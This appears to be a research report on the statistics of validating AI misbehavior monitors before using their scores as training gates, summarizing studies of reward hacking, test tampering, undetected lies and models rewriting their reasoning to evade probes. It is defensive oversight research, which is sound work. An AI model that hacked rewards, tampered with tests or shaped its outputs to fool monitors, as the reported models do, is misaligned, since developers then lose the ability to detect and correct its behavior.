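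| AUROC | Separation | Unlabeled scores for the kurtosis test | Labeled rollouts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.775 | 1.07 | 19,000 | 17 |
| 0.86 | 1.5 | 2,800 | 10 |
| 0.92 | 2 | 750 | 7 |

The number of unlabeled scores needed rises steeply because, at small separations, the excess kurtosis shrinks with the fourth power of the separation, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the excess kurtosis. Halving a small separation therefore multiplies the required sample by up to 2⁸ = 256. A different test wouldn't help much, because the mixture improves the fit by only about 0.0002 nats per score when the departure from normality is this slight. BIC wouldn't favor the mixture on average until the batch contained roughly 80,000 scores.

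Knowing how widely scores vary within each group makes the problem much easier. Chen, Li and Liu (2016), in *Sample-size calculation for tests of homogeneity*, give a formula for normal groups with a known standard deviation of 1:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / δ⁴, where δ² = γ(1 − γ)d².

Here γ is the share of rollouts in one group, d is the separation, and z_α + z_β is 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. For the monitor with an AUROC of 0.775, δ² is 0.25 × 1.14 = 0.285, so about 150 scores are enough. The test can use the variance because mixing the two groups raises it from 1 to 1.285.

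A developer might estimate the within-group standard deviation from a model trained without the loophole. But if the estimate were 1 and the true value were 1.13, a batch with a single population would have the same variance as the mixture, and the test would falsely detect a second population. Chen and colleagues also recommend checking the formula by simulation. In their normal, binomial and Poisson examples, the simulated power averaged 78% against a target of 80%, but in a few cases it missed the target by as much as 10 percentage points.

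### What a small labeled sample can establish

Beating chance is a weak requirement for a gate. With 17 rollouts per class, an AUROC of 0.775 has a standard error of about 0.08, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.93. The interval in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, which had 14 exploits, is similarly wide. A developer needs about 160 labeled rollouts per class to estimate this AUROC to within 0.05.

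The rarer misbehavior is, the more labels the developer needs. If 1% of rollouts misbehave and the developer labels rollouts at random, the rank test needs about 870 labels, of which only about nine would be misbehaving rollouts. At a base rate of 0.1%, it needs about 8,700 labels to include the same nine. The extra honest labels help a little, since the test would need 17 misbehaving rollouts if there were equal numbers of each class, but it needs at least nine no matter how many honest rollouts are labeled.

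Labeling the highest-scoring rollouts finds misbehavior faster, but it leaves out the cases the monitor misses. A developer can cover both by sampling high-scoring and lower-scoring rollouts at different rates. Suppose a batch has 10,000 rollouts, and the developer labels the top 100 by score and a random 100 of the other 9,900. Each randomly sampled rollout then represents 99 rollouts in estimates for the batch. If the random sample contains one hack, the estimate is 99 hacks among the 9,900, but that estimate is very uncertain.

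### Can a developer detect ten hacks in 10,000 rollouts?

When misbehavior is rare, it affects skewness more than kurtosis. For a group with share p and separation d, the skewness of the pooled scores is

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d³ / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)^(3/2),

and its standard error is about √(6/n). At a separation of 2.5, a skewness test with 80% power needs about 140 scores if 10% of rollouts misbehave, 2,500 if 1% do and 200,000 if 0.1% do. These numbers assume that honest scores are perfectly normal. At a base rate of 0.1%, the misbehaving group adds a skewness of only 0.015, and real honest scores could easily be skewed by more than that.

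If the distribution of honest scores is known, the developer can do better by looking at the upper tail. In the 1990s, Yuri Ingster worked out how far a small group's scores must be shifted before any test can detect the group in a very large sample. In his setup, a share n^(−β) of the n scores comes from the shifted group, and the shift is √(2r ln n) standard deviations. Detection becomes possible when r exceeds β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and when r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1.

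With 10 misbehaving rollouts in 10,000, the share is 0.001 = 10,000^(−3/4), so β is 3/4 and both formulas give r = 1/4. The detection boundary is therefore a shift of √(2 × 0.25 × 9.21), or about 2.1 standard deviations. Identifying the misbehaving rollouts requires r to exceed β, so the shift must exceed √(2 × 0.75 × 9.21), or about 3.7 standard deviations. Between these two values, a developer may be able to tell that a batch contains misbehavior but not which rollouts are responsible.

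At a shift of 3.7, a threshold of 3.7 would catch about five of the ten hacks with one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 3.1 would catch about seven, with ten false alarms. Catching nearly all the hacks with almost no false alarms would require a shift of about 6.4.

David Donoho and Jiashun Jin showed in 2004 that a method called higher criticism reaches Ingster's detection boundary even when the number of shifted scores and the size of the shift are unknown. It converts each score to a p-value, the chance that an honest rollout would score at least as high. For every possible cutoff, it counts the p-values below the cutoff, subtracts the number expected if every rollout were honest, and divides the difference by its standard deviation. The largest result is the test statistic. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) uses higher criticism as a benchmark, along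 with a likelihood ratio test that requires both the number of shifted scores and the size of the shift.

The boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit, and a real batch of 10,000 needs a larger shift. We can see this with a simpler test that looks only at the highest score. At this level of rarity, it has the same theoretical boundary as higher criticism. If honest scores are standard normal, the highest of 10,000 exceeds 4.41 about 5% of the time. With ten misbehaving rollouts in the batch, the chance of exceeding 4.41 depends on their shift:

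| Shift of the misbehaving rollouts | Chance that the highest score exceeds 4.41 |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 16% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 3.5 | 87% |

So a shift at the boundary is barely detectable in practice, and 80% power takes a shift of almost 3.5.

The test also depends heavily on knowing the far tail of the honest score distribution. Suppose honest scores follow a Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, which has slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. About three honest scores in 10,000 would then exceed 4.41, and the test would raise a false alarm in about 95% of honest batches. A few hundred honest validation scores would probably include none above 4.41, so they couldn't reveal this difference.

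### Labels needed for a threshold

A false positive rate is a proportion, so its standard error with n independent honest rollouts is √(F(1 − F)/n), where F is the true rate. For a 5% rate and 300 honest examples, roughly the number used to set Cundy and Gleave's thresholds, this is √(0.05 × 0.95/300) = 1.26 percentage points. A threshold that flags 5% of these examples could therefore have a true rate from about 2.5% to 7.5%. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 honest rollouts.

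Estimates of the false-alarm rate at stricter thresholds depend on a handful of examples. If three of 300 honest rollouts exceed the threshold, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. If none do, the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is F, the chance of no false alarms in n honest rollouts is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n for F, which is called the rule of three.

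| Honest rollouts with no false alarm | Upper limit on the false positive rate | False alarms this would allow in 10,000 honest rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If 0.1% of rollouts misbehave, a gate that raised no false alarms on 300 honest examples could still flag ten honest rollouts for every misbehaving one. The developer would need about 3,000 honest examples without a false alarm to rule out more than roughly one false alarm per misbehaving rollout.

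The rule of three also applies to misbehavior below the threshold. Suppose a developer reads 100 random rollouts from the 9,900 that a gate let through and finds no hacks. Up to about 3% of the 9,900 could still be hacks, which is nearly 300 rollouts.

Estimating the true positive rate requires examples of misbehavior, which are usually harder to collect than examples of good behavior. If a gate catches 80% of hacks, a test on 20 hacks estimates that rate to within about 18 percentage points either way, and a test on 100 hacks estimates it to within about 8. Getting within 5 points takes roughly 250 hacks.

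Honest examples are easier to collect from a model trained with the loophole closed. But collecting more of them won't correct for a difference between the validation data and the training run, like the one that distorted Wong and colleagues' thresholds.

### Eight rollouts per prompt

All these calculations assume independent rollouts, but some prompts may cause false alarms on several of their rollouts. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect corrects for this. Here ρ is now the correlation between false alarms on two honest rollouts of the same prompt.

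If ρ is again 0.5, about 300 honest rollouts from 38 prompts, eight from each, give as much information as about 67 independent ones. If none are flagged, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of 3/67, or 4.5%, instead of 1%. The standard error of an estimated 5% rate also rises, from 1.26 points to 2.7. When a sample has no false alarms, ρ has to come from other data, because the sample can't show how false alarms cluster.

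To reach an effective size of 300 with eight rollouts per prompt, the developer needs 1,350 rollouts from about 169 prompts. Taking more rollouts from the same prompts has limited value because the effective number per prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this example. If labels are the main cost, labeling one rollout from each of 300 prompts is better than labeling eight from each of 38.

Repeated rollouts are more useful for comparing hacks with honest responses to the same prompt, because the prompt's effect on the scores cancels out. The design effect applies only to averages and proportions, so the developer has to use simulation to estimate the power of tests of the distribution's shape.

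### When a fit finds only one group

A study of AI benchmarks shows that the number of trials can determine how many groups a method finds. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used records of language models that had attempted each task 80 times. They assumed that each task has its own probability of success and that these probabilities follow a mixture of one to four beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fitted the mixture to 5 to 80 trials per task and used BIC to choose the number of components.

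BIC selected one component in 95% of all fits. On a set of 3,600 science questions, it selected one component every time with five trials per question, but at least two in 75% of the fits with 35 or more trials. The questions and models were the same, so the change came only from the additional trials.

Suppose half of the questions have a success probability of 0.3 and half have 0.7. With five trials, the average numbers of successes are 1.5 and 3.5, and each group has a standard deviation of about 1, so the counts overlap heavily. With 35 trials, the averages are 10.5 and 24.5 and each standard deviation is 2.7, so the averages are more than five standard deviations apart. Tironi and colleagues point out that counts from m trials determine only the first m moments of the distribution of success probabilities (its average, the average of its square, and so on). A mixture of H beta distributions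 has 3H − 1 parameters, so five trials can identify at most two components.

The number of tasks matters as well. On competition mathematics benchmarks with 30 tasks each, BIC selected one component in 98% of fits, including some that used all 80 trials. BIC's penalty depends on the number of tasks because each task supplies one observation, however many times the model attempts it.

A developer looking for prompts that invite hacking would face the same problem. With only eight rollouts per prompt, the number flagged is a noisy measure of how often that prompt leads to a hack, and BIC may choose one component even if there are two kinds of prompt. The result with five trials was weak evidence for a single population, since the same method usually selected two components when it had more data. That later result doesn't prove there are two populations, though, because a second beta distribution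 can also compensate for a poor fit by the first.

Averaging several judge ratings of each rollout can help for the same reason. If all the variation within each group were independent noise in the ratings, averaging four ratings per rollout would double the separation of the monitor with an AUROC of 0.775 from 1.07 to 2.14. The kurtosis test would then need about 580 rollouts instead of 19,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because honest rollouts also differ in ways that averaging ratings doesn't remove.

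## What goes wrong in training when the gate rests on a poor split?

None of the four studies discussed here directly tests whether checking separation before gating prevents these failures. The most direct test would train two sets of models with the same monitors, gating one set only if the scores passed a separation test and the other regardless. The studies instead vary the monitor, the threshold or the treatment of flagged responses, and measure how much the trained model misbehaves. The claim that a separation test would have prevented the failures is an inference from their results.

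Zhou and Tao (2026) come closest to testing this in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They required each monitor to reach an AUROC of at least 0.65 on stored rollouts before using it in training. But they never trained a model against the one monitor that failed, so their experiment can't show whether the requirement helped.

### How many lies must a detector catch?

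Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 prompts. Each prompt gives the model sensitive information and a question that touches on it, and comes with one truthful and one deceptive answer. A probe sent suspicious answers to the expensive labelers, who notice lies. A reward model, a network trained to predict the labelers' preferences, then supplied the rewards for GRPO. Cundy and Gleave varied the probe's true positive rate by moving its threshold and kept the rest of the setup fixed.

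Models trained with a sensitive detector were mostly honest. In one run where the detector's true positive rate was 95%, 8% of responses were lies. The share of lies jumped to more than 85% once the true positive rate fell below about 75%, and it was 93% in a run at 57%. The threshold for this jump is uncertain. The paper puts it at about 60%, 70% or 75% in different places, and a more accurate reward model raised it.

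The training method mattered as much as the detector. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model generates the responses it learns from, so training can reinforce whichever lies earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which leaves little chance to explore. With DPO, deception stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates and rose gradually as the detector got weaker.

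Regularization also made a large difference. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which here had already been trained on the labelers' preferred answers. With the same detector and threshold, at a true positive rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one produced undetected lies in about 90% of responses. At a true positive rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

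These results depend heavily on the exact threshold, which the validation data could not determine precisely. Cundy and Gleave set their thresholds on 325 prompts. With their detector, a false positive rate of 1% gave a true positive rate of about 91%, and a rate of 0.1% gave about 68%. The first is on the safe side of the jump, and the second is close to it or past it. In a sample of 325 honest answers, a 1% rate means about three false alarms and a 0.1% rate means about a third of one. Even a threshold that flagged no honest answers in the sample still caught 50% to 60% of lies, and Cundy and Gleave estimate that they would have needed thousands of examples to set stricter thresholds.

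Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They adjusted the regularization during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model. At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. They ran the largest model only once, but the downward trend held excluding that model at true positive rates of 80% and above.

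For every model, the experimenters counted a lie as "undetected" if the probe scored it below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training. When the detector was set to catch 99% of lies, the training threshold was lower than 0.999, so it would have flagged some of the lies counted as undetected.

Larger models could have done worse, because a better reward model learns more accurately that cheap labelers prefer undetected lies. At true positive rates of 80% or less, the larger Llama reward models had a stronger preference for such lies. But the larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and regularization kept them near that starting point. In a regression across the runs, the two factors had effects of similar size.

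### When the detector's data don't match the training data

On matched data, all of Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors had AUROCs above 0.98. But when they trained the detector on answers written by other models and applied it to the trained model's own answers, a threshold strict enough to let few lies escape flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful answers. Detectors trained on MASK, a different dataset of lies, flagged over 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers while catching 90% of lies.

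These false alarms did not clearly make the trained models more deceptive. Under the standard procedure, a false alarm only wastes expert time, but a gate that automatically subtracts reward would penalize the model for it.

A monitor can also have a high overall AUROC but separate some kinds of lies poorly. To collect lies in the models' own words, the experimenters usually instructed the models to deceive, but 271 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 2,979 lies and 122 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 2,928 appeared without any instruction. Over all the lies, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98. When only the uninstructed lies were compared with truthful answers to the same prompts, the AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. At the threshold in use, the detectors flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

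This matters for a gate because nobody instructs a model to lie during ordinary training. But the poor split may be partly due to the labels. Many of the uninstructed lies misled by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

Zhou and Tao had a more basic mismatch, because they tested their probe at one position in the text and used it at another during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems with one visible test, which the model could pass by hardcoding the expected answer. Hidden tests showed when it had done so. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.775 on stored rollouts when it read the activations at the end of the code. During training, the software added a short exchange asking the model whether it had been truthful, and read the probe after that exchange. The score there was about one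 billionth from the first step to the last.

A constant score can't steer training, and the three runs with this probe ended with hacking in 95% to 97% of responses, about the same as the 98% without a monitor. The result is little evidence about whether a working probe would have helped, but it shows that an AUROC describes a whole procedure, including the token at which the probe reads, and that changing any part of that procedure can make the AUROC irrelevant.

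### When does an honest attempt earn more than a hack?

A gate changes behavior by changing rewards, so it helps to calculate the average reward for each kind of response. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, and it loses 3 if the monitor flags it. T and F are again the true and false positive rates, and s is the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem.

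- A successful hack always passes the tests, so it earns 3.5 − 3T.
- An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3F.

The honest attempt earns more when T − F exceeds 1 − s. The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking usually took off, so T − F had to exceed 0.65. The table applies the formulas to two simulated monitors, which err at random at a fixed rate, and to real monitors, using their error rates measured before training.

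| Monitor | T | F | T − F | Hack earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Deception probe, 5% target | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Deception probe, 10% target | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
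| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

The first row comes from Wong and colleagues. By the same calculation, a monitor with random errors must be more than 82.5% accurate for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty. The deception probe is well below that accuracy at either threshold, and the Qwen judge is just below it.

This condition can be met without a gap between the two groups' scores. If both groups' scores are normal with equal spread, a separation of about 1.9 standard deviations is enough to reach a T − F of 0.65 with the threshold midway between the means. Scores that close together have a single peak, so a dip test would not detect two groups. Two groups 3 standard deviations apart can have two clear peaks, but if the developer sets the threshold to flag only 0.1% of honest rollouts, the monitor catches just 46% of hacks, and hacking still earns more reward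 on average than honest behavior. A test of separation before training would therefore rank the second monitor higher, even though only the first removes the incentive to hack at these thresholds.

The solve rate matters as much as the monitor. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of coding problems on which the untrained model succeeded 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. At those rates, T − F would have to exceed 0.80, 0.62 and 0.51. Models trained on easier problems did hack less often, with or without a monitor. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, on average.

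Without a monitor, a successful hack always gets more reward than an honest attempt, so the formula can't explain those runs. A model has to discover the hack before it can get rewarded for it, and on easier problems it gets more reward for correct solutions in the meantime. Doubling the training time on the easiest set hardly changed the results, so hacking wasn't just delayed.

Cundy and Gleave's rewards give a different break-even point. An undetected lie earns 2, a detected lie −1 and the truth 1, so a lie earns 2 − 3T on average, where T is the share of lies the detector catches. Lying stops earning more than the truth once the detector catches a third of lies. The same rewards show why a developer would want a detector. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a tenth of the responses are lies, and using the expert labels for random checks leaves the average reward for a lie at about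 1.5. A detector that catches 80% of lies lowers it to −0.4.

But their models became deceptive at true positive rates of around 60% to 75%, roughly twice the break-even rate. At those rates, the average lie lowered expected reward, so the models must have found lies that did better than average.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

Suppose a model can hack in ten equally common ways, and a monitor always catches nine of them and never the tenth. Its true positive rate is 90%, and with Wong and colleagues' rewards the average hack earns 0.8. But the nine kinds it catches earn 0.5 each, while the tenth earns 3.5, more than anything else the model can do. Training makes the tenth kind more common, and as it replaces the others, the monitor's true positive rate falls toward zero.

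If the monitor instead missed 10% of each kind of misbehavior at random, no kind would earn more than 0.8 on average, and the model would have nothing to learn from the misses. Both monitors have the same true positive rate and could have the same AUROC.

Wong and colleagues tested this idea by building monitors from the true labels and flipping some of them at random. These simulated monitors matched or outperformed real probes and judges of the same or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's problem-solving ability. Even the simulated monitors with 70% accuracy did so, while the real probe was 76% accurate and the real judge 86% accurate on test data collected before training.

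This is good evidence against the idea that a gate needs a clean split. A monitor that is wrong about three responses in ten, with no gap of any kind, did at least as well as monitors with much better figures. However, those were real monitors that mostly failed, and by the calculation above, hacking still earns more reward than honesty under a 70% accurate monitor. A developer also can't build such a monitor without knowing the true labels. The simulation shows that errors do much less damage when nothing about a response predicts them.

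Cundy and Gleave's deceptive models show the opposite case. In the run with a true positive rate of 57%, almost all of the model's responses scored below the detector's threshold, so its lies were worth nearly the full 2 points. The scores did not resemble those of either the honest or the deceptive examples in the dataset. Many were still well above the scores of honest answers, so the detector could still help identify lies, but it needed a lower threshold, which would have caused more false alarms.

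A sensitive detector also helps by leaving few undetected lies in the labeled data, which makes it harder for the reward model to learn their pattern and pass it on. When the detector caught 70% of lies, the more accurate reward model recognized about 55% of the undetected ones as such. When the detector caught 88%, it recognized only about 35%.

Monitors of the same kind tend to share weaknesses, so using several may not make the errors much more random. Wong and colleagues trained models against Qwen3 235B as the judge and looked at three runs in which its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in training fell by 30% to 34%.

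### How separation decays during training

Wong and colleagues ran each condition with ten random seeds and, in the basic setup, aimed for a false positive rate of 5%. They counted a coding run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the model's rate of correct solutions fell far below its original level. Most runs with either the basic probe or the basic judge met this definition. The model solved slightly more problems after training against the judge than it had before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe. A model trained without the loophole did far better than both.

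Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which monitor would hold up during training. The judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each caught 67% of hacks on the test data, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 3.5% and AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.82, respectively. Yet models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although the experiment covered only four. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen and hurt GLM.

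With probes, the decay had two stages. The model first moved toward hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Once hacking was common, the model's internal activations also changed, so the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The experimenters measured this change by running the same response through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. The probe affected training only through the reward, so a penalty alone was enough to produce the change.

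Better separation before training did help against hacking. A probe trained on hacks from the same coding environment had an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.84 for the general deception probe, and it suppressed hacking. The activations did not drift when the experimenters reran the three seeds that had supplied the probe's training data. On new seeds, however, they drifted about as much as with the weaker probe, so the better split did not keep the probe intact.

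One run shows why behavior alone can't reveal this damage. The experimenters used the deception probe with a low threshold, and at the start it flagged about 60% of responses. The model never hacked during the run, so these were all false alarms. Over training, the probe got worse at detecting hacks. The share it caught in a stored set of real hacks fell from 89% to 48%. By the end it also flagged almost none of the model's responses, which could be mistaken for success. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the gate would have missed about half of the hacks.

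In another environment the model wrote short biographies, and a reward that overvalued detail encouraged it to invent facts. A probe for invented facts caught 68% of the hacks in test data at a false positive rate of 32%, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training. If its false positive rate stayed the same, it was flagging hacks no more often than honest biographies. The model may have adapted to the probe, or the new hacks may simply have differed from those in the test data.

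Zhou and Tao found that a monitor's scores may give no warning. Besides the probe, they tested two monitors based on how early a model settles on its final answer. Like the reasoning-effort detector TRACE, both make the model answer from partial reasoning, but they count how often that answer matches its final one. On 256 stored rollouts, SCL (self-commitment latency), which does this at five points, had an AUROC of 0.751, and Cut, which does it at one, had an AUROC of 0.732. The judge that failed the requirement had an AUROC of 0.505.

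The table shows the results after 120 steps of training. The runs for each monitor differed only in the random seed.

| Monitor | Seed | Median monitor score | Responses that hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| SCL | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| SCL | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Cut | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Cut | 1 | 0 | 13% |
| Cut | 2 | 0 | 9% |

The hidden tests showed that three of the models hacked almost all the time, but a developer watching the scores would have seen six successes. In those three runs, the model had changed its written reasoning so that the score no longer reflected the hack. The average scores were no more helpful than the medians. For Cut, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average, 0.020, against 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

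The penalty made low scores easy to reach because it applied only to responses that scored above the average for their prompt, like the group-mean rule that can split honest responses in two. If all the responses to a prompt have the same score, none is penalized, so the penalty doesn't push the model toward any particular score. This doesn't explain why the same low scores went with such different behavior.

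The experiment shows that both outcomes are possible with the same monitor and the same low scores. No test of the scores before training could have distinguished these runs, because each monitor had passed with the same results for every seed. Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs or to say which monitor is better. All the runs also used very weak regularization, a setting in which earlier work had often found hacking and evasion.

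### Penalizing flagged rollouts or dropping them

Wong and colleagues compared three ways to use the same monitor: a penalty that grows with the score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and screening. They also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct solution.

When penalties were light or infrequent, the model learned to hack despite them and had no need to evade the monitor. Across setups, a larger penalty relative to the rest of the reward correlated with less hacking (−0.65) but also, for probes, with somewhat more drift in the activations (−0.24, where negative drift means lower probe scores). A larger penalty also discourages hacking in the reward calculation. If the penalty is w times the reward for a correct solution, honesty yields more reward than hacking when w(T − F) exceeds 1 − s. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the required T − F to about 0.33,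 and even the deception probe's 0.41 exceeds that.

The side effects can be worse than the hacking. When the experimenters combined the doubled penalty with one that grew with the score, the model collapsed in 40% of runs, giving only wrong answers that the probe didn't flag. In the example they describe, nearly all the responses flagged just before the collapse were false alarms.

False alarms can push a model toward not trying. Suppose that all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong. Fifteen are honest attempts that the monitor flags, so with a penalty of 3, each gets a reward of 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The last makes no real attempt, is not flagged and gets 0.5. GRPO gives each honest attempt an advantage of −0.26 and the last response +3.9, so the update strongly favors the response that didn't try.

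Screening avoids this problem because a flagged rollout has no effect on the reward comparison. With probes, screening also prevented any drift in the activations, but the models could still learn the hacks that the probe missed. With judges, screening did not help.

Dropping bad examples can fail to prevent hacking even when the separation is perfect. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, which removed every response labeled a hack from training, and four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. Their label counted a response as a hack only if the model had replaced the tests and its solution was otherwise wrong. Responses that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in training and received full reward, so the habit of replacing the tests still spread.

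The behavior to prevent was tampering with the tests, but the split, though exact and based on perfect labels, only separated correct from incorrect solutions among those that tampered. A penalty would at least have made the labeled hacks less likely, whereas screening only withholds their reward. This is why the experimenters later combined screening with a low threshold, so that the gate would also remove many responses that resembled hacks without meeting the definition.

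### Poor monitors that worked

That combination led to one of the clearest successes for a weak monitor. In Wong and colleagues' medical environment, patients' questions included a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and agreement with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5, so the model learned to agree too often. The probe for this behavior had an AUROC of only 0.65. If both groups' scores are normal with equal spread, their means are 0.54 standard deviations apart, which is far too close for the combined scores to show two peaks.

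At a threshold that flagged 10% of honest answers, the probe caught 18% of the hacks, and a penalty had no effect on hacking. The experimenters then lowered the threshold until the probe caught 75% of hacks and flagged 48% of honest answers, switched from a penalty to screening, and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

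Such a crude gate was enough partly because a correct answer already earned twice the reward of a sycophantic one, so the gate didn't have to reverse the incentive. It dropped three quarters of the hacks and about half of the honest answers, which roughly halved the ratio of hacks to honest answers in the remaining data. All three changes contributed, so the result was not due to the low threshold alone.

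The same approach helped much less with the biography probe, where hacking fell by only 9 points and the screening and easier prompts slightly hurt. A more capable judge with a lower threshold eliminated the hacking there. Training can therefore tolerate a high false positive rate in some conditions, but this can't be relied on.

In a second case, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a cheaper version of their procedure that skips expert review and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not it is true. Their detector, trained on MASK, flagged about half of the truthful answers when set to catch 99% of lies. The trained 8-billion-parameter model told about as many undetected lies as one trained with expert review.

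Again, the expected rewards favor honesty despite the errors. A lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3 × 0.99 = −0.97. A truthful answer earns 1 if it passes and −1 if the detector flags it, which averages 0 at a false positive rate of 50%. If flags on the two answers to a prompt are independent, the simulated labelers would still choose the truthful one about 69% of the time, compared with 87% under expert review. The labels are much noisier, but much of the noise averages out over tens of thousands of examples.

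In earlier work with this version, Cundy and Gleave found that deception fell as the detector became more sensitive but rose again at true positive rates above 90%, where false alarms became common. They suggested that the reward model had learned more about the detector from the false alarms. The increase came largely from one run, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce it at much higher false positive rates.

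Both studies measured honesty, but DolusChat has no measure of answer quality, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test whether training harmed the model's other abilities. If the false alarms fell mostly on one kind of honest answer, such as long or cautious answers, training would discourage them and the deception rate wouldn't show it.

The pairs in the dataset also made false alarms less harmful than they might be elsewhere. Each pair contained one truthful and one deceptive answer, so when a sensitive detector wrongly flagged the truthful answer, it nearly always flagged the lie too. In ordinary preference data, most pairs might contain two truthful answers of different quality. If the detector wrongly flagged only one of them, the rewards would be −1 and 1, and the simulated labelers would prefer the unflagged answer 88% of the time, even if it was worse.

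## What should be checked before a score becomes a gate?

Checks before training can show that a score is unfit to use as a gate, but they can't guarantee that a gate will work, because a model may learn to evade even a good monitor. The order of the checks matters because a developer who has seen some results can adjust the later steps to fit them.

### 1. Write down the decision rule

A developer who sees the scores before setting the pass criteria can keep changing the threshold, the test or the definition of misbehavior until the monitor passes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* avoided this by recording its criteria before collecting the data for each study. A judge had to separate exploits from honest failures with inflated scores at an AUROC of at least 0.70, and flag at most 20% of all honest failures. A checklist for the judge and a summary of how each action changed the task had both looked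 promising in pilot data, but they failed the recorded tests.

Gemini passed with an AUROC of 0.80, but its 95% interval began at 0.66, so it would have failed a rule requiring the whole interval to exceed 0.70. That stricter rule is safer for a gate because a monitor tested on 14 exploits can pass the looser one by luck.

The rule must also define misbehavior, including whether failed attempts count, such as when an agent deletes one failing test but still fails another. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, under prompts that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. On problems with editable tests, activation monitors trained only on successful exploits ranked attempts poorly. Their AUROCs within the same problem ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, and most were below chance. Training on all attempts raised them to between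 0.96 and 0.998. It made much less difference on problems where the agent couldn't edit the tests.

Finally, the rule should state what each result will lead to: a sharp gate, a graded penalty, human review or no gate at all.

### 2. Plot the scores on both scales

The developer should plot a probe's raw outputs next to its squashed scores, because squashing can create a second peak or hide one. A judge's scores should be plotted with one bar per rating, to show which ratings it gives most often. Separate plots for each task and for short and long responses take little extra work, and may show that a second peak comes from a single task.

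### 3. Score honest and planted rollouts

Scoring a set of rollouts known to be honest shows how scores for honest behavior are distributed and how high they reach. The set should include honest failures and unusual but legitimate solutions, since these are the most likely to cause false alarms. A model trained with the loophole closed is a good source of these rollouts, but someone still has to check them.

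A second set should contain planted misbehavior. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) offer a useful model in *BAITBENCH*. They gave AI agents three kinds of machine-learning task, each with an optional shortcut that raised the public score but not the score on hidden data. In one, the agent could look up a user's past values when it was supposed to predict new ones. Judges classified 57% of runs as reward hacking, which left many honest runs on the same kinds of task for comparison. On the two prediction tasks, the hidden error exceeded the public error by a median of 1.005 in runs labeled as hacks and 0.012 in the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their labels, but a developer could use the gap itself as a label.

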